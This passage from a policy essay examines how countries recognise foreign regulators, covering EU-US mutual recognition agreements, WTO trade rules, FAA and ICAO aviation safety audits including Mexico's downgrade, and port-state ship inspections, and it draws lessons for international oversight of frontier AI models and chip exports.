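A government that reforms its rules to gain access has to pass two tests. Officials must find the rules good enough, and politicians must then allow recognition. If q is the chance of passing the technical test and r is the chance of political approval after that, the overall chance of access is

p = q × r

Better rules can raise only q. Suppose access is worth 100 to a country, and a reform that costs 30 would raise q from 50 to 90 per cent. If political approval is certain, the reform raises the expected value of access from 50 to 90, a gain of 40, which is more than the cost. If politicians approve only half the time, the expected value rises from 25 to 45, and the gain of 20 is less than the cost.

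The country could improve its chances of political approval by giving way in the other dispute. But that would require concessions unrelated to the quality of its rules, and in 2021 the Swiss government decided that the concessions were too great. Other governments may also conclude that they should keep their concessions for the political negotiations rather than make them by improving their regulation.

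Switzerland maintained its standards and adopted the EU's device rules while the Commission was refusing to update the agreement. Loyens & Loeff also describes a proposal to bring Swiss rules on company disclosure closer to the EU's, but accepts that recognition remains a political decision. Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to meet EU product rules anyway, so the Swiss government has a reason to align its law even without recognition. A country that adopted AI safety rules only to obtain foreign chips would have much less reason to keep those rules if the exporter withheld the chips for an unrelated reason.

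## Mutual recognition agreements and trade law

The agreement that lapsed for Swiss medical devices is of a type that requires much less of governments than an adequacy finding, because each side keeps its own rules. Even these agreements have proved difficult to make work. The EU and the United States signed one covering six sectors in 1998, but only two of the sectors were working by 2016, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. Those two accounted for about a fifth of the trade that governments had expected the agreement to cover.

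### How a laboratory tests for a foreign regulator

Under the 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States, a German laboratory could test a modem against American rules before the modem was sold in the United States. A laboratory must first be approved through a three-step process.

1. An authority in the laboratory's own country checks its competence and nominates it.
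2. The other side has 60 days to confirm or oppose the nomination. It can keep the laboratory off the list by documenting doubts about its competence.
3. Once the laboratory is on the list, its home authority audits it regularly and compares methods with the other side.

Regulators also had time to build confidence before they had to rely on each other. For telecoms equipment, this period lasted two years. The importing side's regulators evaluated foreign test reports, so they could assess the laboratories while they still made the decisions.

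Several safeguards remained afterwards. If one side doubts a laboratory and two joint committees fail to settle the matter within ten days each, that side can suspend the laboratory. A regulator can ban or recall a dangerous product immediately, as long as it explains why within fifteen days. Either side can leave the agreement with six months' notice. These clauses protect the public from unreliable laboratories, but they can't overcome a regulator's reluctance to trust competent ones.

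Recognition does not carry over from one agreement to another. If the EU accepts tests from a Japanese laboratory, its agreement with the United States does not require the United States to accept them too. Countries that rely on bilateral agreements therefore need one for every pair, or n(n − 1)/2 agreements for n countries. Four countries need six agreements, and ten need 45.

### Why telecoms worked and other sectors stalled

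| Sector | What each side would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Laboratory tests and certificates | Working |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Laboratory tests and certificates | Working |
| Electrical safety | Laboratory tests and, in the United States, safety marks | EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Recreational boats | Certificates of compliance | Out of operation since 2006 |
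| Medical devices | Factory audits and reviews of some low- and medium-risk devices | Still not working in 2016 |
| Medicines | Factory inspections | Revived in 2017 |

Telecoms equipment suited mutual recognition for several reasons. A phone must work with other companies' networks, so manufacturers and regulators already had reasons to cooperate. Correia de Brito and colleagues add that the supply chains for such equipment span many countries, and that testing delays are expensive. Both sides also chose laboratories by similar international standards. Finally, a laboratory can measure a radio signal without deciding how much risk society should accept.

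The telecoms annex was to take full effect only after each side had accepted a representative number of laboratories for electrical safety, a much harder sector. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* record that the joint committee amended the telecoms transition and then began listing laboratories. The amendment was fortunate because mutual recognition for electrical safety failed, which could have kept the telecoms annex from taking full effect.

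The electrical safety arrangement between the United States and Europe was unequal. A European laboratory needed recognition from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, before it could certify equipment for American workplaces, whereas an American laboratory's report mattered in Europe only if the authorities challenged a product. OSHA was supposed to rely on European authorities to inspect the European laboratories. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), OSHA did not do so, and numerous consultations brought no solution. This is only the European account, and OSHA had an understandable reason for caution because it would have to answer for any injury that a poor laboratory failed to prevent.

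The three-year confidence-building period for medical devices ended in December 2001 with neither side ready to list any testing bodies, and the two sides extended it by two years. During the next twelve months, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducted six joint audits of European manufacturers and verified two European testing bodies, one in Britain and one in Germany, as FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002) reports. The annex required a substantial number of approved bodies on each side before recognition could begin, which would have taken a long time at that pace.

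The device annex also asked the FDA to rely on private companies abroad. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of consumer groups, said it was unacceptable to transfer regulatory duties to private bodies in another country.

*Transatlantic MRAs* (Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, 2015) traces part of the trouble to the negotiations. In 1995 the EU added three sectors in which its industries were relatively competitive, to balance the deal, and most of the problems arose there. Trade officials could exchange one sector for another, but this did nothing to convince the regulators who had to rely on foreign tests. The paper also finds that companies often had cheaper and faster ways to get equally competent testing outside the treaty, which reduced the pressure to rescue it.

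### The revival of medicine-factory inspections

The 1998 medicines annex covered factory inspections, not decisions about whether a drug was safe and effective, and it never took full effect. From May 2014, European and American teams audited each other's inspection systems, according to CAI's *EU-US MRA Fully Operational*. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA could inspect factories to a level equivalent to its own. That November the FDA recognised a first group of European regulators, including those of France, Italy and Spain, and it added others as it finished assessing them.

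RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* explains that delay or failure could have ended the EU-US agreement on pharmaceutical inspections, because the 2017 deal allowed termination if the FDA had not assessed every member state by 15 July 2019. The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28, four days before that date. The assessments had taken five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

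Recognition spared regulators inspections and also saved companies work. Since July 2019, European importers of human medicines made in the United States have not had to repeat the quality tests on each batch if the manufacturer has already done them there, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Either side can still inspect a factory itself in exceptional cases. In May 2026 the FDA finished assessing Europe's regulators of veterinary medicines. Human vaccines and products made from human plasma remain outside the working arrangement.

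A confidence-building period was clearly not enough by itself, because medical devices had one too. The later medicines deal succeeded under different conditions. The FDA examined government inspectorates that did the same job as its own staff, and recognition could start with the first group without waiting for the rest. Missing the deadline also carried a penalty, whereas the medical devices committee just extended its deadline. Two cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most, but they all gave the regulator a reason to finish the work and a way to control the risk.

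The agreements can be valuable when they work. The European Commission cites estimates that they increase the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent. But they are a weak way to spread safety standards. TACD reported that American regulators conceded that mutual recognition does not necessarily raise standards, and warned that linking two systems could make later improvements harder. The medicines case comes closer to raising standards, since a regulator with a poor inspection system had to satisfy the FDA before the factories it oversaw could benefit.

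### What AI testers could share now

Article 39 of the EU AI Act already provides for a similar arrangement. A testing body outside the EU may do the work of a European one if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

Mutual recognition agreements have limited reach under the EU's AI Act. Sekine explains in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves certain purposes, such as education, employment or border control. For most systems in the second group, the developer can do the assessment itself, so there is no European testing body for a foreign one to replace. These bodies also do not certify frontier models, whose developers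 have separate duties under the Act. And because the foreign body tests against EU rules, its own country could sign an agreement without having any AI safety law.

*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) is a United Nations University study of how Britain, South Korea, China and Singapore could bring their AI rules closer together. It compares the four countries' rules on self-driving vehicles, education and data flows. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the study. It recommends a global benchmark for AI safety and security, along with international technical standards that avoid duplication. It also warns that countries can interpret the same words, such as "privacy" and "security", differently. Because of the areas it covers, the study is more useful for cars and schools than for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Self-driving vehicles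 are still a promising place to start aligning rules, because they are physical products that laboratories can test repeatedly.

Some frontier testing could also be shared now. A British institute could run an agreed set of tasks on a specified version of a model and send the results to the US or South Korean government. Auditors could check whether a developer restricts access to its model weights, keeps records of incidents and follows its own procedures. These are questions of fact, and the importing country would still decide whether a model's success rate on a cyberattack test was acceptable, just as the FDA decides which medicines to approve.

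Regulators could build confidence in each other's tests by separately testing the same model. Suppose two institutes each draw 200 harmful requests at random from the same large pool, and the model complies with 6 per cent of them in one institute's test and 11 per cent in the other's. If the institutes use equally effective methods, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. With 2,000 requests each, the same gap would almost certainly mean their methods differed. They could then check whether one had worded its requests more cleverly or graded the answers more strictly.

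Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would be harder to share, because governments may not want to reveal the questions. A foreign regulator would then have to trust a result it could not reproduce. Results also go out of date when a developer changes the model or someone finds a new way around its safeguards. A certificate should name the exact version of the model tested and expire quickly, and a regulator should be able to reject it at once if new evidence casts doubt on it.

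### What trade law requires

Whether or not they sign recognition agreements, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have duties to each other, the most important of which is equal treatment. A member generally may not treat imports from one member worse than similar imports from another, and it may not use internal rules to favour its own products over imports. For services, the duty to treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally applies only in sectors that a country has agreed to open.

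Sekine notes that AI can fall under trade rules for either goods or services. A robot that contains AI is a good, while a model that customers use online is more naturally a service. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers only goods. It requires product rules to restrict trade no more than necessary and to follow relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. It also encourages countries to negotiate mutual recognition.

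Trager and colleagues suggest that their International AI Organization could set such standards, which would make a ban on uncertified AI easier to defend. But the organization would certify how a government supervises developers, whereas the agreement deals mainly with products and their production methods. The agreement also expects an international standard-setting body to be open to all WTO members, so a standard from a small group of chip-producing countries might not qualify.

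Article VII of the services agreement allows a country to recognise some foreign standards and not others, but the country must give other interested members an adequate chance to negotiate similar recognition or show that they deserve it. The country may not use recognition to discriminate, and it must notify the WTO. Saluste argues that the article covers EU data adequacy findings because they automatically authorise a foreign country's companies to receive data. Another scholar, Neha Mishra, would apply it only to the American framework, in which companies certify themselves. No member has notified the WTO of an adequacy finding, so the question remains unsettled.

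If Saluste is right, a country that issued AI adequacy findings would need an application process open to everyone. Saluste notes that the Commission's unpublished option of combining domestic law with other legal tools could count as discrimination if the Commission did not offer it to all candidates. A decision like the one on Swiss stock exchanges would also be hard to defend as a judgement about standards, because the Commission withdrew recognition even though it had found the rules equivalent.

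A measure that breaks these rules may still be lawful under an exception. The general exceptions cover aims such as protecting human life and health. WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They then ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The member must also apply the measure without arbitrary discrimination. The security exceptions allow a member to do what "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations.

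### An import ban on AI services

Suppose country A bans online AI services from every country whose safety law it considers inadequate. Country B has no such law, but one of its developers passes demanding independent tests. The ban treats B's services worse than similar ones from approved countries, so A would probably need an exception under trade law.

The aim should be easy to justify. Trager and colleagues think that a ban based on internationally agreed standards would probably pass the necessity test if it reduced the risks from AI. Sekine, who examined the EU AI Act rather than their plan, considers necessity the biggest hurdle for rules that keep AI systems off the market. Necessity seems even harder to show for a ban on whole countries, because A could test the developer's model instead.

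The closest precedent is a WTO dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but objected that the United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. They also objected that it turned away shrimp caught with approved turtle-saving equipment if the shrimp came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised policy.

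Under trade law, a country may make imports depend on a foreign government's rules if it accepts different rules that are equally effective. This resembles the EU's test of essential equivalence. Suppose country A bans AI models from country B until B passes a safety law. A would be on safer legal ground if it also let a careful developer in B qualify for access on its own. But this would make the ban less effective at changing B's law, because the developer with the most to lose from exclusion would no longer need to lobby its government for a safety law.

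A country that requires safety tests for foreign models must also regulate its own companies. In a 2005 dispute over an American ban on remote gambling, the appeal judges accepted that the ban protected public morals. The United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. A country that excluded foreign models for lacking safety tests while letting its own developers skip them would have the same problem.

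The security exception helps A less than Trager and colleagues imply when they cite its broad wording. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on transit, a WTO panel held that an emergency requires something like armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability, and that political or economic differences are not enough. Sekine concludes that the EU could not rely on the emergency ground for the AI Act in peacetime, although a later panel suggested that emergencies need not always involve defence. A might have a case against a country whose models were being used in a major cyberattack, but would be unlikely to have one against a friendly country that had only failed to pass a law.

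### A ban on chip exports

Trade rules for goods generally forbid bans on exports as well as imports, including bans that work through licences. Governments may restrict goods that directly or indirectly supply a foreign military, so blocking chip sales to an army's data centre would be relatively easy to defend. Blocking sales to a hospital because its country lacks an AI safety law would need another justification.

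The exporter could argue that withholding chips protects human life from untested AI. To succeed, it would have to explain why inspecting the buyer's data centre would not be enough. It would also have to apply the condition consistently. If it sold the same chips to an ally with equally weak rules, or to unregulated developers at home, its claim that the ban was necessary for safety would be hard to believe. Diplomatic exceptions therefore weaken both the legal case for a condition and the incentive to meet it.

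An exporter may ignore this risk. China began a WTO dispute over American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO could not review questions of national security. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often block the result by appealing. Even a final victory may achieve little for a small country. After the gambling dispute, arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year, which was too little to put much pressure on Washington.

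## Judging the states that oversee foreign airlines and ships

When a Mexican airliner lands in Houston, its passengers are relying on officials in Mexico City who checked the pilots' training and the airline's maintenance. American inspectors can look over the aircraft at the gate, but they can't repeat years of supervision. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries therefore accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews, as long as the issuing country applies at least the minimum international standards. Checking whether it does requires judging the foreign regulator, a method Trager and colleagues borrowed for their International AI Organization.

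Shipping also relies on the country where each ship is registered to supervise it. But shipowners can choose where to register, and some choose a country that will do little to supervise them.

### How ICAO audits a regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the standards, began auditing its member states in 1999. Its auditors examine eight elements of oversight, as ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains. Between 2022 and 2024 they used a list of 790 questions and marked each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A country's score is

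(satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A country that satisfied the auditors on 490 of 700 applicable questions would score 70 per cent. Each question has the same weight, so an out-of-date manual can lower the score as much as a failure to discipline a dangerous airline. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

The average score of 159 countries rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, but the gains were uneven.

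| Element of oversight | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Organisation and funding of the authority | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

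Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the first five elements, which cover what a regulator needs in order to work, but by only 3.7 on the last three, which cover the work itself. In western and central Africa, the score for aviation law reached 83 per cent, while the score for resolving safety problems was only 36. One reason may be that a new regulation is easier to prove than its enforcement. ICAO can check the regulation from its headquarters in Montreal, but it usually has to send a team to see whether inspectors enforce it.

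Over the same decade, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that its audits help, and it may be right. But a certificate that never expired would have been misleading in many of the 39 cases where the score fell.

### Category 1 and Category 2

ICAO cannot close a market to foreign airlines, but the United States can close its own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, rates foreign regulators under a programme it traces to a foreign airline's crash in New York in 1990. It assesses every country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or operate flights on which American airlines sell seats under their own names. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the rating concerns the country's ability to meet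 international standards, not that of individual airlines. The FAA uses ICAO's standards, so it does not ask other countries to copy American rules.

The FAA puts a country that meets the standards in Category 1 and one that doesn't in Category 2. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States under closer surveillance but can't add any. Those with no existing flights can't start. Either group can still offer a new service by hiring aircraft and crews from an American airline or one from a Category 1 country, because a competent regulator then supervises the flight.

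The freeze on new flights is hard to explain purely as protection for passengers, because existing flights are no safer than new ones. It makes more sense as pressure on the country. The FAA can credibly threaten a freeze because it strands no one, and the country loses more as its competitors expand.

### Mexico's downgrade

The FAA remotely assessed Mexico's regulator, the Federal Civil Aviation Agency (AFAC), in October 2020 and February 2021. On 25 May 2021 it lowered Mexico's safety rating to Category 2, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation* reports that the FAA never published the detailed deficiencies. Mexico's federal auditor, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación, later described them in *Desempeño de la Agencia Federal de Aviación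 Civil*.

The FAA team made 28 findings across all eight elements. AFAC issued binding circulars in place of proper regulations, with little consultation. It had no system for paying technical staff enough to keep them from leaving for the industry, and it did not train them for all their duties. Its surveillance was too weak to catch errors in airlines' operating certificates or to ensure that pilots and controllers met the language requirements. The team also saw no evidence that AFAC took appropriate action when its inspectors found a problem.

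The downgrade affected 13 airlines with 222 routes between the two countries. They couldn't open new US routes or put larger aircraft on existing ones, and US airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own codes. Mexican workshops lost the right to maintain US airlines' aircraft. A committee chairman told the lower house of parliament that US airlines had announced 35 new routes by April 2023, while Mexican airlines could open none (Cámara de Diputados, 2023). Another deputy said that Mexican airlines had carried three million fewer passengers. Both were arguing for a bill to regain Category 1, so they had a reason to choose striking figures, but the freeze on routes is not in dispute.

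The downgrade hurt good airlines along with bad ones. AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021) reports that Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said the decision was "not about Aeromexico", Delta's Mexican partner, but about its regulator. This is unfair to a careful airline, but it also gives that airline a reason to demand a better regulator. In March 2023, Mexico's airline chamber urged legislators to pass the bill before their recess (Forbes' *Aerolíneas piden aprobar cambios para recuperar Categoría 1 en seguridad aérea* (2023)).

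### How Mexico regained Category 1

The FAA offered help as well as imposing a penalty. Under a July 2021 agreement, four of its specialists would make up to ten five-day visits. The two regulators had settled four of the findings during the assessment, and they divided the work on the rest into 97 tasks. By 1 April 2022 they had closed all 28 findings. In June the FAA team rehearsed the next formal assessment and found 39 new failings.

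AFAC had worked through the list without becoming a reliable regulator. The Auditoría Superior de la Federación reached much the same conclusion. When it asked AFAC to work out why the original failings had occurred, AFAC sent back its plan for answering ICAO's audit questions. The auditor rejected this response. The reforms had some substance, since Mexico had created 160 new inspector posts in 2021. But that year AFAC had files for only 277 of the 432 inspections that its air-safety directorate had planned. Where inspectors had found problems, almost a quarter of the files had no evidence of follow-up.

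In April 2023 Mexico's lower house voted 470 to none for a reform that, among other things, strengthened AFAC's power to issue technical rules. The decree was published on 3 May. *Mexican Aviation Stuck in Category 2* (Hanna, 2023) reported in June that the government had expected to regain Category 1 in April, but that the FAA had carried out another assessment and kept the country in Category 2. The FAA restored the Category 1 rating on 14 September, after more than two years of joint work (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023).

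The June refusal is the best evidence that the FAA was judging more than the statute. It also counts against a political explanation for the restoration, though remarks by Mexico's president suggested one. Andrés Manuel López Obrador thanked President Biden and called the restoration a sign of very good relations, but also said that Mexico had met all the requirements, according to Aviacionline's *AMLO announces Mexico’s return to FAA Category 1 status next week*. Because the FAA did not publish its detailed findings, outsiders can't check whether it treated Mexico as it would have treated a less important neighbour.

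The pressure changed Mexican law and staffing, but such changes may not last. The FAA had already downgraded Mexico in 2010, and Mexico had made reforms and regained Category 1. The FAA suggested then that the country needed a more autonomous regulator. Mexico created AFAC nine years later, with the staff and budget of the office it replaced, and lost Category 1 again within two years.

The rating also covers only part of aviation safety. The FAA had concentrated on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. After the FAA restored Mexico's rating in 2023, an ICAO audit found serious failings in Mexico's supervision of air navigation services, which include air traffic control, according to Aviacionline's *Auditoría de OACI revela falencias en supervisión de servicios de navegación aérea*. Governments that reform to regain access have the most reason to fix the areas the other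 side will check.

A country also needs enough to gain from reforming its regulator. The European Union bans unsafe airlines, and in December 2024 its list had 129 of them, 100 of which were there because regulators in 15 countries were inadequate (European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024)). The European Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) calls the list a strong incentive for other countries to improve. But Kyrgyzstan's airlines were added in 2006 and were still on it in 2024. The EU has since removed them after reforms, according to Travel Tomorrow. For a country whose airlines had little prospect of much business in Europe, the ban probably cost too little to make reform urgent.

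### Do better regulators prevent accidents?

Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, found a relationship between countries' compliance with ICAO standards and deaths in commercial aviation. They also found associations with national income and population. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary this widely, since most countries have no deaths in a typical year and a single crash can kill hundreds. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Spence (2013) found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial operations.

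The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, reports that ICAO also found that its early audit scores correlated with accident rates. These results make it likely that the audits measure something real. They are much weaker evidence that an audit or a downgrade makes flying safer, because a well-run country may have a good regulator, new aircraft and modern airports. A better test would follow downgraded countries over time and compare them with similar countries that kept their rating.

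ICAO has tried to compare accidents over time by applying the lowest fatal accident rate between 1975 and 1999 to the traffic of later years. The actual number of accidents was far below this projection. But crediting the audits with the whole difference assumes that safety would have stopped improving in 1999 without them, and ICAO itself attributes part of the improvement to better technology.

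A single country has too little data to settle the question. Mexico's accident rate rose from 0.31 to 0.40 per 10,000 operations between 2019 and 2021, which is consistent with the FAA's poor assessment of Mexico's aviation regulator, AFAC, but the pandemic disrupted traffic in the same years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA also certifies Boeing's aircraft, and other countries had long trusted its work. When it certified the 737 MAX in 2017, foreign regulators relied largely on its review to approve the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did so under an agreement that let it focus on selected questions instead of repeating every test. The FAA had in turn delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

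One new feature was software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. During development Boeing gave the software more power over the aircraft, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

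China's regulator was the first to ground the 737 MAX, on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. Britain and the EU grounded it on 12 March and Canada on the 13th. The FAA knew most about the aircraft but was among the last to act, grounding it a few hours after Canada.

EASA then stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft. It insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, carried out a wider review of the flight controls, and sent its own pilots to test the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again that November, but EASA waited until January 2021 and added its own conditions. For example, it allowed pilots to switch off a stall warning that had sounded falsely and distracted the crews, and it barred the aircraft from certain high-precision approaches.

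One American panel appointed after the crashes called the FAA's certification process effective while urging improvements, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. An international panel convened by the FAA was more critical and found that the agency had not known enough about what MCAS did. The international panel is more persuasive on this point, because foreign regulators would probably not have approved the original design so readily if the FAA had understood and explained it.

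Recognition had spread one mistake to dozens of countries. EASA could recover because it still had engineers and test pilots able to do the work, which a small country would not have had. A British AI regulator that accepted American assurances, as Caputo and colleagues propose, would need to keep enough expertise to question those assurances.

A state's independent safety decisions can also be hard to interpret. China did not clear the modified aircraft until December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Its relations with Washington were poor throughout, so it is difficult to tell how much of the delay was about safety.

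### Why shipowners choose their regulator

An airline can't easily escape a strict regulator by moving its registration abroad, because most agreements on air routes require each country's airlines to be owned and controlled by its own nationals. Shipowners face no such barrier in practice. A ship takes its nationality from the country that registers it, called the flag state, which must inspect it and issue its safety certificates. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but lets each country set its own conditions for registration.

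An open registry accepts ships regardless of who owns them. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the largest, which together register nearly half of the world's merchant tonnage. A Greek owner might register a Korean-built tanker in Liberia and hire a Filipino crew. Most owners want low taxes, quick paperwork and freedom to recruit crews from anywhere. Some also want a flag state that won't make them repair the ship. A registry earns fees from every ship, and it can lose customers if it enforces the rules strictly.

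Suppose that a strict flag costs an owner $500,000 a year in fees and upkeep, and a lenient one costs $300,000. If an inspector in a foreign port finds the ship unsafe and detains it, the owner loses another $500,000. With a 5 per cent chance of detention under the strict flag and 15 per cent under the lenient one, the expected totals are $525,000 and $375,000, so the lenient flag is much cheaper. The strict flag is cheaper only if the chance of detention under the lenient one exceeds 45 per cent. Port inspections therefore have to be frequent, or their consequences severe, to discourage regime shopping.

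An open registry can be a good one. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both run open registries, have earned places on the Paris Memorandum's white list, the best of its three lists.

### The white, grey and black lists

Under the Paris Memorandum, a 1982 agreement, maritime authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors check certificates, crews and equipment, and detain ships that are too dangerous to sail. About 4 per cent of inspections led to a detention in 2024, up from about 3 per cent in 2019.

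The Memorandum also uses these results to judge flag states. It counts each flag's inspections and detentions over three years and compares them with a benchmark detention rate of 7 per cent. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

black limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

white limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list. The square-root term allows for chance, so a flag whose ships deserved detention 7 per cent of the time would land on the black list by chance only about one time in twenty.

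A flag with 200 inspections goes on the black list if it has 21 or more detentions (the limit is 20.4) and on the white list if it has seven or fewer (the limit is 7.6). For a flag with 2,000 inspections, the thresholds are 160 and 120. The larger flag is blacklisted at a detention rate of 8 per cent, while the smaller one has to reach 10.5 per cent, because a small sample is less reliable. A small registry with no detentions still needs about 50 inspections to get on the white list.

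Inspectors then combine the flag's colour with a ship's age, type and record, and with its management company's performance, to rate the ship's risk. A high-risk ship is due for inspection every five or six months, and a low-risk ship only every two or three years. Only ships with a white-listed flag can be low-risk. The Memorandum's members can also ban a ship after its third detention within three years if the flag is black-listed, or within two years if the flag is grey-listed.

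A careful owner therefore has a reason to leave a badly rated registry or press it to remove its worst ships. The lists are also harder to alter for diplomatic reasons than an adequacy finding, since anyone can redo the calculation. Hundreds of inspectors make the underlying judgements, and although they may differ in strictness, they have little to gain from favouring a particular flag.

The three-year period is a weakness because an owner can move a ship from a black-listed flag to a new registry that has too few inspections for the Memorandum to rate. The owner can't erase the ship's own history as easily, because the ship keeps the same identification number from construction to scrapping.

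### Ships with no real flag

The owners of tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil in defiance of sanctions have taken regime shopping further. As the United States, Britain and the EU sanctioned individual ships, the big registries removed many of them. The owners first turned to small registries that could do little to supervise ships. When those registries also came under pressure, some owners bought fraudulent registrations, often from websites that sell certificates in a country's name without its authorisation.

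The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, which tracks Russian oil exports, counted 90 tankers in Russia's sanctions-evading fleet flying false flags in September 2025, six times as many as in December 2024. In November 2025 Gambia removed 72 tankers from its register over fraudulent certificates. The next month American forces seized the *Skipper*, a tanker falsely flying Guyana's flag, near Venezuela. In January 2026 the French navy boarded the *Grinch*, a tanker coming from the Russian port of Murmansk, on suspicion that it was also flying a false flag.

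Port inspection does little to constrain these ships. A tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in India or China can pass along the European coast without entering a port where the Memorandum's inspectors work. And when a flag is fraudulent, there is no regulator to downgrade. But the fraud creates another risk for the owner, because the law of the sea lets a warship board a vessel that has no nationality.

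### Is AI more like aviation or shipping?

Frontier AI resembles aviation. Only a few companies can train the most capable models or make the chips for them, just as Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so a regulator can know every company involved. Further from the frontier, AI is more like shipping. Thousands of companies rent computing power or adapt open-weight models, and a developer can move a job to a data centre in another country much faster than an owner can reflag a ship. Chips can also reach a banned buyer through a third country, although the data centre that receives them stays in one place.

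Inspectors can at least examine the chips and buildings. Ships have to enter port to earn money, and an inspector there can find a rusted lifeboat even if the ship's certificates are in order. A model served over the internet doesn't pass through a similar checkpoint. A foreign regulator can send it test questions, but the answers won't show how the developer guards the weights or what it is training next. The importing country has to rely on the developer's home regulator for those matters, just as it relies on an airline's home regulator to oversee maintenance.

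Accidents are perhaps the most important difference. In 2025 commercial airlines had 85 accidents on 38 million flights, or about 2.2 per million, according to ICAO. That rate is low enough for passengers to accept but still gives regulators enough accidents to learn from. Two crashes in less than five months showed the world that the FAA had misjudged the 737 MAX. Even in aviation, regulators can learn from accidents only if someone investigates them. Mexico recorded 348 accidents and incidents in 2021 but established the probable cause of only five.

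Weak AI oversight could go unnoticed for much longer than weak oversight of airlines or ships. If criminals stole a model from a poorly supervised developer and used it to attack a hospital abroad, the hospital might never learn which model they had used or which government was responsible for overseeing its developer. The first unmistakable accident could also be very serious. An AI certifier would therefore have to look for direct evidence of enforcement, such as when a regulator last made a developer delay or change a model. Enforcement is also a weak point in aviation, where regulators score lowest on resolving known safety problems after a quarter of a century of audits.

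## The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its standards are not legally binding, and it has no power comparable to stopping foreign airlines from adding flights, as the United States can, or detaining a ship, as port inspectors can. The think tank CNAS (2022) describes it as a 65-person body in Paris. Yet countries have changed their laws to satisfy it. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said that fewer than ten countries had criminalized terrorist financing in 2001, and that almost every country now has a strong law against it.

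### From evaluation to listing

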